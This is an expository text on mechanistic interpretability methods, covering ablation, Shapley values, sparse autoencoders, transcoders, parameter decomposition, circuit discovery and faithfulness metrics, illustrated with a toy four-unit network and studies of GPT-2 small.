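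An exact calculation requires testing every coalition, so it is practical only for small groups. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) applies it to three inputs within a single attention head, which have only eight combinations: the query and key, which determine where the head attends, and the value, which determines what it copies. For larger groups, analysts sample random orders. One hundred orders of GPT-2 small's heads would take about 14,400 runs for each model input, and the estimate for a unit like h1 would still have a standard error of 0.05. *Mechanist* (2026), which discusses Shapley values for input features, advises researchers to report the amount of computation and the approximation error.

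The result also depends on what replaces the missing units. If we use their averages over the four inputs instead of zero, the score is 1.05 even with all four units replaced. The decision is then yes for every coalition, so every Shapley value is 0.

Averaging hides how the components work together, even when the calculation is exact and the replacement is suitable. The table compares the original network on (1,1) with the rewired one, and with a version whose threshold is 1.5, which needs both h1 and h2 to output yes. Missing units are set to zero.

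| Network | Which of h1 and h2 are 1 | Without h1 | With h1 alone | Shapley values of h1, h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | both | yes | yes | 0.5, 0.5 |
| h2 rewired as a backup | h1 only | yes | yes | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Threshold raised to 1.5 | both | no | no | 0.5, 0.5 |

The Shapley values don't show whether the network would still work without h1. In the rewired network, they also give h2 half the credit for a decision it had no part in. With only a few components, an analyst can avoid both problems by listing the result for every combination and recording which components were active in the intact network. This takes four runs for h1 and h2, but would take more than a million for 20 attention heads.

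## Should the parts be neurons, combinations of neurons, or weights?

The overdetermination in the four-unit network depends on treating h1 and h2 as separate parts. We can also describe the same two activations by their sum, s = h1 + h2, and their difference, d = h1 − h2. The score is then s + 0.1·h3 + 0·h4. On the input (1,1), setting s to 0 changes the decision from yes to no, and changing d has no effect. The network is the same, but ablating s reveals a cause that none of the single-unit ablations revealed.

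Every causal test requires choosing which parts to alter, because with ablation and patching we only learn about the parts we alter. Mueller and colleagues distinguish parts that line up with neurons from parts that don't. A layer with n neurons has 2ⁿ possible groups of neurons, which an analyst could in principle list. Weighted combinations of neurons form a continuum, so nobody can list them all, and finding useful ones requires a tool outside the network, such as a classifier or an autoencoder.

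### Neurons and superposition

Neurons can be studied without an extra tool, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which Sawant and Krejčí (2026) describe in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* as compressing many features into a limited number of dimensions.

Suppose a network has to represent three features, A, B and C, with two neurons whose activations can be negative. It can give each feature its own direction, 120 degrees apart:

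A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer can detect a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, adding the products and replacing a negative total with zero. If only A is present, the detector for A gives 1 and the other two give 0. If A and B are both present, their detectors give only 0.5 each. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together.

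Ablating either neuron disturbs more than one feature. Setting the first to zero removes A completely and lowers the detectors' response to B and C from 1 to 0.75. Setting the second to zero leaves A intact but makes B and C indistinguishable. Averaging these effects over a dataset would show how much each neuron matters for that mixture of features, but not what any one feature does.

Early studies of single neurons mostly used image classifiers, and tested whether the neurons that respond most selectively to one class, such as dogs, matter most to the network. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) ablated feature maps, which are groups of neurons that apply the same weights at different places in an image, and found that removing highly selective maps did no more damage than removing unselective ones. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early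 training* (2023) found that removing selective neurons from a trained ResNet-50 image classifier did less damage than removing random ones.

These studies measured overall accuracy, which can hide effects on particular classes. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes earlier experiments in which ablating a selective unit made the network worse at some classes, though not always the one the unit responded to. Accuracy on other classes often rose enough to leave overall accuracy unchanged. Such a unit could explain why the network recognises certain images even if ablating it doesn't change overall accuracy.

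Redundancy complicates the results too. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) cites work in which removing two neurons together often did more damage than the two separate removals combined. Some experiments that removed many units in succession suggested that selectivity helps the network after all. The single-unit results are good evidence that we can't infer a neuron's importance from what it responds to, but they don't show that neurons are the wrong parts to study.

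### Learning a dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition by rewriting an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. If x is the list of activations in a layer, the autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(W₁(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W₂f + b

and training adjusts W₁, W₂, b and c to minimise, on average over many activations,

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

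Here f is a list of latents, usually much longer than x, and each column of W₂ is one latent's direction. The first term of the loss measures how badly x̂ reconstructs x. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises active latents. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls this penalty typical but mentions alternatives, such as TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest latents.

The penalty determines which units the analyst gets. In the two-neuron example, the directions for A, B and C add up to zero, so a dictionary containing them could reconstruct the activation for A equally well from latents of 1, 0 and 0 or from latents of 2, 1 and 1. The penalty is λ for the first set and 4λ for the second, so training favours the first. The method assumes that only a few features are active at a time. If this is false, it may produce tidy units that the network doesn't use.

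The loss also doesn't include the network's output, so Mueller and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders as correlational. As with probes, an analyst still has to test the result by intervening.

A transcoder has a similar form, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so the first term of its loss becomes ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖². An analyst can then trace which features lead to which others without going through the original neurons. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can contribute to the outputs of several layers.

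Both methods let an analyst make more specific changes. With a suitable dictionary for the two-neuron example, we could remove A without disturbing B or C. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases in language models. For each of 1,500 phrases, they selected the best unit and checked the text that activated it most strongly. Transcoder features fired on the right phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases, while individual neurons almost never did.

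However, the units depend partly on the size of the dictionary. As it grows, one broad feature may split into several narrow ones. For example, a punctuation feature may become separate features for punctuation in different kinds of text. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of features its transcoders used rose almost in proportion to the number available. A claim that a behaviour depends on 20 features therefore means little without the size of the dictionary. The dictionary also fails to reconstruct part of the activation, so a circuit built from its features may omit something that matters to the behaviour.

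### A better case for neurons

Some of the evidence against neurons comes from comparisons with sparse autoencoders that used the coordinates of the MLP's output rather than the activations of its neurons, as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. The MLP produces this output by multiplying the activations by a final weight matrix. The difference matters because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which can tie features to individual neurons, while nothing comparable ties them to individual coordinates of the output.

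Arora and colleagues tested both choices on Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" rather than "has". Circuits built from neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from output coordinates. With a more accurate way of ranking components, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, making neurons as compact a basis as sparse autoencoder features. Subject-verb agreement is a narrow task, though, and a small circuit can contain neurons that do other things in other contexts.

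Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 publicly available transcoders and found that many of their features were close copies of neurons. They counted a feature as a match if the directions it read and wrote were both close to those of the same neuron. In late layers, these features made up 57.9 per cent of all feature activity in a Gemma model with one billion weights and 82.8 per cent in one with 27 billion. The share was much lower in early layers. It also depended on the transcoder, and was only 13 to 25 per cent in a series that ranged from 32,000 to a million features.

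The neuron-like features were also more reproducible. In the narrowest transcoders of that series, about 7,600 of the 8,100 neuron-like features had a close counterpart in a second transcoder trained from a different random start, compared with only about 2,200 of the other 24,000. This suggests that the neuron-like features reflect something in the MLP itself, while many of the others may belong to just one of several equally good ways to reconstruct its output.

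How accurately a method reconstructs an MLP's output is an imperfect guide to how well it preserves the model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a simple linear correction to their combined output. The resulting model matched the original's predictions better than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately. Some of the detail that transcoders reproduce is therefore real variation in the activations that is irrelevant to the predictions.

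Neurons in these experiments were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their highest activations, but noticeably harder over their full range, because weaker activations occurred in several different kinds of context. A typical neuron-like feature fired only about a third as often as the neuron it resembled, so it covered only some of the situations in which the neuron was active.

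### When patching a direction opens a new pathway

Researchers can also search for a direction by its effect. Distributed alignment search, a method from Atticus Geiger and colleagues, trains a direction so that patching along it changes the network's answer in a chosen way. Let a be the activations on the input we copy from, b the activations on the input we change, and v a direction of length one. The patched activations are

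b + (v·a − v·b)v

This replaces only the part of b that lies along v. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the output as intended even if the network doesn't normally use v. This happens when v combines a "disconnected" direction, whose value differs between the two inputs but has no path to the output, with a "dormant" direction, whose value could change the output but is the same on both inputs.

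Units h4 and h3 can play these parts. Suppose we patch from (1,0) into (0,0):

- Patching h4 alone changes nothing, because its outgoing weight is zero.
- Patching h3 alone changes nothing, because h3 is 0 on both inputs.
- Patching along the direction halfway between them sets both to 0.5 and raises the score by 0.05.

The last patch makes it look as if x1 affects the score through this direction, although x1 normally doesn't affect it through either unit. The effect is small only because h3 has a small outgoing weight. If that weight were 2, the same patch would raise the score by 1 and change the answer from no to yes.

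Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 small, using the task with John and Mary. They found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to carry the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed very little to the task. They expect similar directions in many MLP layers between two components that communicate a feature, because many directions of activation don't affect the output of an MLP's final weight matrix. They also show that changing a fact with ROME is closely related to patching a single direction, which would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing had not located them. Makelov and colleagues don't reject the method altogether, since they also found a direction in the residual stream that passed further tests.

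In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They see these effects as part of how networks distribute information over many neurons. They don't find it suspicious that a useful direction has a part that the next weights ignore, because an ordinary set of activations usually has one too.

Their main objection is to the test for illusions, which removes the part of v that the next weights ignore and checks whether patching still has a similar effect. They apply it to a toy network that Makelov and colleagues had used, whose three hidden units take the values x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the third carries the signal. Patching the third unit from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. With the ignored part of its direction removed, the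 same patch raises the output only to 1.8, so the test wrongly counts the third unit as an illusion.

The test does worse when we compare the correct unit with a direction that does open a new pathway. Patching along an equal mixture of the first two units also gives an output of 5, although the second unit is always 0 without patching. After removing the ignored part, 40 per cent of the effect remains, compared with 20 per cent for the correct unit. Wu and colleagues note that the original implementation rescales what remains of the direction to length one, and expect this to make the problem worse. In this network, rescaling restores the full effect for both directions, so the test would flag neither.

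Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2 small. Patches in its MLP layers produced the intended name in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, whereas the model solves the task 91.6 per cent of the time without them. Makelov and colleagues had measured changes in the logit difference, which can be large without changing the answer. So the experiment gives much better evidence of a hidden influence on the logit difference than of a pathway that controls the answer.

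The criticism of the test seems right, but it doesn't remove the original worry. The patch along h3 and h4 produces a combination of activations that no input produces, so it shows what the network can be made to do but doesn't explain how x1 affects the score when the network runs normally. We can check this by patching both units in full, which leaves the score unchanged because h3 is still 0. A similar check in a real model would be to patch the whole layer that contains the direction, though backup components elsewhere could hide a real effect.

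### A weight the whole model needs

The parts could also be weights. A weight belongs to the network itself, and removing one changes the computation on every input. In the four-unit network, setting h1's outgoing weight to zero has the same effect on the score as ablating h1.

Mengxia Yu and colleagues reported in 2024 that some language models have a "super weight", a single weight whose removal ruins the model's ability to produce sensible text. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms the effect in two OLMo models, with one billion and seven billion weights. It also reports that searching by size doesn't find super weights in every modern model, because removing very large weights sometimes does nothing. Yu and colleagues had found super weights through unusually large activations, so other models might have super weights that aren't among their largest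 weights.

A super weight counts as a cause of almost any output under the simplest test, which is whether removing it changes the output. If the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", removing the weight prevents that answer, but it also prevents "Rome" for the Colosseum and every other sensible completion. The weight helps explain why the model can answer at all, but not why it answers Paris rather than Rome, because the weight is present in both cases. To show that the weight explains the choice of city, an analyst would have to find a change to it that alters which city the model names but leaves the model's other abilities intact.

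Bushnaq and colleagues found a similar case in a small language model that closes brackets in text such as "< u , v >". When they removed all but one of a proposed circuit's attention-output components in the last layer, the probability of the right bracket fell only from 0.547 to 0.498. Removing the remaining component essentially destroyed the prediction. They think this component mainly keeps later activations at their usual size, rather than working out which bracket to use. The component with the largest effect in an ablation experiment may therefore do little to explain the behaviour being studied.

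### Components that add up to the network

A single weight may be too small a unit, since the network can spread one operation over many weights and use each weight in many operations. Parameter decomposition looks for combinations of weights that add up to the network's original weights, with only a few combinations needed on any input. A sparse autoencoder instead decomposes the activations that the weights produce.

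Dan Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition in 2025. It estimates a component's importance from attributions, which approximately measure how much the component affects the output. A component that covers every weight takes as much memory as the network, so the approach was hard to scale. Later that year, Bushnaq and other members of the group proposed stochastic parameter decomposition, which splits one weight matrix at a time into simpler matrices and tests their importance with random ablations.

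Researchers developed these two methods mainly on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. Bushnaq and colleagues report that parameter decomposition can recover such mechanisms even when they are spread over several neurons or rely on superposition. In a transformer trained on a toy task, the stochastic version also found induction heads, which continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. These are useful checks, but the computations of a language model may not divide into parts as cleanly.

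The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition or VPD, writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each component c reads the activations along one direction, v_c, and writes its result along another, u_c. The matrix Δ contains whatever the components leave out. In the four-unit network, we could split the input-to-hidden weights into two components, one that reads x1 and writes to h1, h2 and h4, and one that reads x2 and writes to h3. On the input (1,0), only the first has any effect. If the connections to h1 and h2 were separate components, we would need both to reproduce the score, so a penalty on the number of components needed favours keeping them together.

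A second neural network estimates the importance g of each component at each token, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each component by a number between g and 1. A component with importance 1 stays in full, while one with importance 0 may be kept, weakened or removed. The objective has five terms:

L = β₁L_adv + β₂L_rand + β₃L_imp + β₄L_freq + β₅L_Δ

L_rand and L_adv measure how far the altered network's predictions depart from the original ones. L_rand chooses the alterations at random, and L_adv searches for the most damaging ones. L_imp averages gᵖ over tokens, where p is a positive constant, and sums the results over components, so it favours explanations that need few components. L_freq adds a further penalty for components that are important on many tokens, to discourage merging unrelated mechanisms. L_Δ keeps Δ small. L_adv and L_freq are the main additions to the stochastic method.

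VPD's adversarial term requires that an analyst can remove unimportant components in any combination without changing the output. Suppose one component adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 3, so VPD has to count both as important. The same requirement rules out a decomposition with a separate component for every training example, because leaving other examples' components switched on would disrupt the answer.

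Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They provided 38,912 possible components, of which 9,972 remained in use. On average, the decomposition marked 205 as important at each token. With up to four times its original capacity, VPD didn't use noticeably more components, unlike the transcoders they trained for comparison.

With only the important components kept, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8 to 12 per cent of its training compute. The decomposition also failed against a sufficiently thorough search for harmful ablations, which showed that some combinations of supposedly unimportant components matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40.2 after 320.

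It isn't clear how robust to ablation an explanation should be. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical case in which many small, unstructured influences normally have almost no effect, but a carefully chosen ablation can make them add up. An explanation that had to be completely robust would have to include these influences. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest asking whether an analyst is likely to perform such an ablation on inputs that matter. This is a sensible practical rule, but it makes the line between important and unimportant components depend partly on how someone intends to use the explanation.

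The decomposition did reveal structure that ordinary units would obscure. In one attention layer, a component that helps form queries interacts with another that forms keys. Removing their interaction from the attention calculation eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head of that layer that had attended substantially to them. Someone studying one head at a time would have seen only part of the operation in each.

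Researchers can also edit a model by changing its components. Bushnaq and colleagues changed what one component writes so that the model would complete emoticons with an "o", as in a surprised face. The edit worked without new training data, but a small conventional update trained on 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects on other text. They had also picked a task with unusually specialised components.

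### Training a network to have fewer connections

Another approach is to train a network whose weights are easier to follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. Each neuron therefore had only a few input and output connections, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

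They compared sparse and ordinary models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target accuracy, replacing everything outside it with average activations. Among models that predicted code about equally well, circuits in the sparse ones had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections. Removing the circuits severely reduced performance on the tasks.

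One of the circuits for closing strings has only 12 nodes and nine connections. A node is a neuron or another single number that the network reads or writes. One neuron detects the opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies information from the second to determine the closing mark.

The researchers used another circuit, which closes nested lists, to predict a failure. The circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. A long list should therefore dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The successful prediction supports the proposed mechanism more strongly than the circuit's size does, because it was tested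 on inputs that the researchers had not used to find the mechanism.

Single weights also seem easier to interpret in these models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary model. But a weight may still take part in several circuits and contribute differently to each. The main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only nine of them. A complete explanation of those components would also have to cover the other 32.

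Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the whole model wider improves this trade-off, but the researchers had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The models also still used polysemantic nodes for more complex tasks.

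An explanation of a sparse model also may not apply to an ordinary one. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an existing model and back. When they changed the sparse model's representation of a quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other kind of quotation mark. A second experiment, on predicting colons in code, had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the models share some useful representations, but successfully changing one representation doesn't show that their whole circuits match.

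### What each choice makes visible

The table compares the units by the changes they make possible.

| Unit | What an analyst can change | What it can hide | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One activation that the network computes | Several features in one neuron, or one feature across many | No extra training, but often hard to interpret |
| Latent in a learned dictionary | One learned feature of the activations | Whatever the dictionary leaves out, and the effect of its size | Training the dictionary |
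| Direction trained for an effect | One chosen piece of information | Whether the network normally uses that pathway | A prior idea of what to look for, and training |
| Single weight | One connection on every input | The different operations that share it | Easy to remove, but there are very many |
| Parameter component | An operation spread over many weights | Small influences that become large in combination | A difficult decomposition, so far shown on a small language model |
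| Weight in a sparse model | One of relatively few connections | How an ordinary model performs the task | 100 to 1,000 times the compute |

If analysts can choose units freely, Franklin-Hall's variables problem returns, because they can construct a direction that has exactly the desired effect but explains the behaviour badly. It helps to check whether any proposed unit reappears when the method is run again, whether it predicts the result of a new intervention, and whether the network produces the relevant activations without intervention.

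Even a part that passes these checks will suit some questions better than others. The sum s is enough to explain why the four-unit network outputs yes on (1,1), but an engineer who wants to know whether the network would still work if one unit broke needs to treat h1 and h2 separately.

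## How is a circuit found, and how is it judged?

Testing units one at a time produces a ranked list, whichever units an analyst chooses. Calling a set of units a circuit is a stronger claim, because a circuit includes the connections between its parts, and those parts should produce the behaviour when everything else is switched off.

### The network as a graph

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a routine that several earlier circuit studies followed. Researchers pick a behaviour, prompts that produce it and a way to measure it. They decide how finely to divide the network, then run patching experiments to remove as many parts and connections as they can.

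Once divided, the network is a graph whose nodes are components, such as attention heads and MLPs. An edge runs from one node to another if the second reads the output of the first. In a transformer, each component reads from the residual stream, so it has an edge from every component in earlier layers. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges by this count. The four-unit network has eight, four from the inputs to the hidden units and four from the hidden units to the score.

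Patching an edge is more specific than patching a node. If an analyst patches a head, every later component receives the changed activation, but if they patch the edge from that head to one MLP, only that MLP does. To run a circuit by itself, the analyst gives the network the clean input and patches every edge outside the circuit with its corrupted value. Each node v then receives

input to v = Σ [ i · z + (1 − i) · z′ ]

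The sum runs over the edges into v. For each edge, i is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if it isn't, z is the sending node's output in the current run, and z′ is its output on the corrupted input.

### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy and colleagues automated the patching stage with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which works as follows:

1. Start with the whole graph and visit its nodes in order from the output back to the input.
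2. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time and patch each with its corrupted value.
3. If this increases the distance between the circuit's output and the full network's by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
4. Stop after visiting every node.

The distance is usually the KL divergence between the two sets of predicted probabilities. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit, so τ determines which influences the analyst treats as noise.

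ACDC closely resembles Strevens's removal procedure and has the same difficulty with redundancy. Suppose the clean input is (1,1), the corrupted input is (0,0), and ACDC keeps an edge only if removing it changes the decision. If it first tests the edge from h1 to the score, the network still outputs yes, so ACDC removes that edge. It then has to keep the edge from h2, and the circuit runs from x1 through h2. If it tests the edge from h2 first, the circuit runs through h1 instead. Conmy and colleagues found that the order of testing affected their results in one case.

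"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" tested ACDC on behaviours that researchers had already explained by hand. In one, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with digits that make a later year. ACDC kept 68 of the model's about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that researchers had already found, and ACDC recovered all five of that circuit's component types. But its success depended heavily on the choice of corrupted prompts, and it failed in some settings.

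### Estimating the effect of every edge at once

ACDC has to run the network again for each edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoid this by estimating each effect from a gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as an activation changes. If e is the activation an edge carries and L is the measure of the output, then

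change in L ≈ (e_corr − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

with the gradient taken on the clean input. Two forward runs and one backward run, which computes gradients, give this estimate for every edge. The analyst then keeps the k edges with the largest estimates, ignoring sign. This is edge attribution patching, or EAP.

The estimate is exact for the four-unit network's score because the score is a weighted sum. Changing h1 from 1 to 0 gives (0 − 1) · 1 = −1. The estimate is useless for the decision, because a tiny change never turns a yes into a no, so the gradient is zero and the estimate is too.

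Smooth measures can have flat stretches too. Suppose L(a) = min(a, 1), and a is 3 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. The true change in L is 0 − 1 = −1. But L is flat at a = 3, so the gradient there is 0. EAP therefore estimates the change as (0 − 3) · 0 = 0 and would discard an edge that determines the result.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, average the gradient over points between the two inputs, a technique called integrated gradients. In the example, the gradient is 1 while a is between 0 and 1, and 0 while a is between 1 and 3. Its average over the whole path is 1/3, and (0 − 3) · 1/3 = −1, which is correct. In practice, Hanna and colleagues use five points. Here those would be 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, only one of which has a gradient of 1, so the estimate would be −0.6. That is still too small, but large enough for the edge to be noticed.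 (In a language model, they blend the numbers that encode the two prompts and let the activations follow.)

On six tasks in GPT-2 small, circuits from the averaged version, EAP-IG, matched the full model's behaviour at least as well as circuits from EAP. The gap was widest on subject-verb agreement, where EAP's circuits failed completely until they contained 1,000 edges. The other methods gave a high score to the edge from the input to the first MLP, which is essential for this task. On the John and Mary task, though, circuits from both gradient methods recovered only about 0.6 of the model's preference for the right name, while circuits chosen by real patching soon passed 0.8.

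It is less clear why EAP works as well as it does. Syed and colleagues tested how well it recovered circuits that people had found by hand, and it beat ACDC on two of three tasks. But on one of those tasks, they found that its estimates correlated only weakly with real patching effects (R² = 0.27). An estimate can be wrong about the size of an effect and still rank the edges usefully. Similarly, Hanna and colleagues found that their own method identified the few most important edges better than EAP did, although its errors weren't consistently smaller. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction to the gradient estimate.

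Overlap with a circuit found by hand is also a questionable test, because two circuits can share many parts without doing the same job. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming a city's country with one for naming a thing's category, as in "diamonds, and other gems". The two shared 58 per cent of their combined nodes. The category circuit recovered 0.61 of the model's performance on countries, but the country circuit recovered only 0.2 of its performance on categories.

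### Attribution graphs

The methods above usually find one circuit for a whole set of prompts. An attribution graph describes the model's computation on a single prompt, in terms of learned features rather than heads and MLPs. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced the method on an 18-layer language model.

The analyst first builds a replacement model by replacing the MLPs with the features of a cross-layer transcoder. For the chosen prompt, the analyst also fixes where each attention head attends and how much layer normalisation rescales the residual stream. The replacement model is then linear between active features, so each edge has an exact weight, equal to the sending feature's activation times a fixed number. Because the method takes the attention patterns as given, the graph can't explain why a head attended where it did.

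*Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the PyPI page for an open-source library, describes a graph in which input tokens, active features and error nodes have edges to later features and to the logits of possible next tokens. The error nodes represent whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce.

The full graph is too large to read, so analysts prune it. They convert the weights into shares of each node's total input, ignoring signs. They then multiply the shares along each path from a node to the output and add the products to get the node's influence. They keep the most influential nodes, up to a chosen fraction of the total influence. On the input (1,1), h1 and h2 each supply 47.6 per cent of the four-unit network's score, h3 supplies 4.8 per cent and h4 supplies nothing. A cut-off of 95 per cent removes h3, but a cut-off of 96 per cent keeps it. The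 graph describes the replacement model, so analysts still have to change features in the original model and check that the output responds as the graph predicts.

### How GPT-2 small chooses a name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced the best-known circuit found by hand. The circuit performs the task with John and Mary, where "John" appears twice and the right answer is "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3 per cent of cases, with an average difference of 3.56. Completing the sentence correctly is harder, because the right name must also be more probable than every other word. The right name had an average probability of 49 per cent, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured an accuracy of 79.7 per cent on a set of similar prompts.

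One simple way to solve the task is to list the names so far, cross out any that appears twice and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 attention heads do roughly this.

| Type of head | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
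| Induction | 4 | Produce a similar signal using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Pass the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly replace the name movers if those are removed |

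"Interpretability in the Wild" worked backwards from the output using path patching. It replaced one head's activation with its value on a sentence with three unrelated names, and froze the other heads so that the change could reach a chosen target only directly or through MLPs. Targeting the logits revealed the name movers, targeting the name movers' queries revealed the S-inhibition heads, and further steps revealed the earlier types of head.

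Wang and colleagues also tested whether the S-inhibition heads signal which name the name movers should avoid or which position. They patched in signals with the wrong name, the wrong position, or both. With an unrelated name but the right position, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. With the right name but the positions reversed, it fell to −0.99, so "John" now had the higher logit. Reversing both gave −3.16. The heads therefore send both kinds of signal, and position has the larger effect.

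The account also led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on spotting a repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. When a sentence about Mary was added in the middle of the prompt, the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. Adding a sentence about John instead had no such effect. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing about the circuit.

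All 26 heads depend on MLPs that Wang and colleagues left on when they tested the circuit. Without any of the MLPs after the first layer, the model could not do the task. In Strevens's terms, the MLPs belong to the explanation's framework.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let M be the full model, C the circuit and F the average logit difference. F(C) is the average when everything outside C is ablated, F(C∖K) is the average when a set of components K within the circuit is ablated as well, and F(M∖K) is the average when only K is ablated.

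- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K of components in C.
- **Minimality:** for every component v in C, there should be some set K of the circuit's other components for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

The criteria give a sensible answer for the four-unit network's decision on (1,1). Let F be 1 for yes and 0 for no, with units ablated by setting them to zero. The circuit {h1} is faithful because it outputs yes. But it isn't complete, because removing h1 leaves an empty circuit that outputs no, while the full network still has h2 and outputs yes. The circuit {h1, h2} is faithful and complete. It is also minimal, because once either unit is gone, removing the other changes the output. Adding h3 would break minimality, because h3 never changes the decision, whatever else is removed.

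These criteria include both redundant units and exclude the irrelevant detail, which neither single ablations nor ACDC did. For the score, they don't determine whether h3 belongs in the circuit. Including it reduces the error by 0.1, and the analyst has to decide whether that is large.

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found was faithful, since its F(C) was 87 per cent of the full model's value, 0.46 short of 3.56. A full check of completeness would test every subset of the circuit, but 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. They instead tested random subsets, whole types of head, and subsets that a greedy search built up one component at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible. Random subsets and whole types revealed no serious gaps, but the greedy search found sets with a mismatch of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the whole effect. These sets mixed heads from several types,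 so the circuit is incomplete in ways that nobody had explained. Every head changed the result by at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference in a suitable test of minimality.

Faithfulness was the weakest of the three tests. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers and a few others, was about as faithful as the full one, but tests on random subsets easily showed it was incomplete.

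### The score depends on the ablation

Later researchers usually report faithfulness as a proportion, often

f(C) = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

where F(∅) is the result with everything ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit recovers the whole effect. This looks like a property of the circuit, but it also depends on how the analyst switches off the rest of the network. On (1,1), a circuit containing only h1 gives 48 per cent of the four-unit network's score if the other units are set to zero, and 74 per cent if they are set to their averages.

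Miller, Chughtai and Saunders compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method (*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, 2024). They then retested Wang and colleagues' circuit, which had scored 87 per cent when nodes were replaced with averages at particular token positions. When they replaced edges rather than nodes, the median score rose well above 100 per cent, although Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of edges. Using activations from other sentences instead of averages lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below zero.

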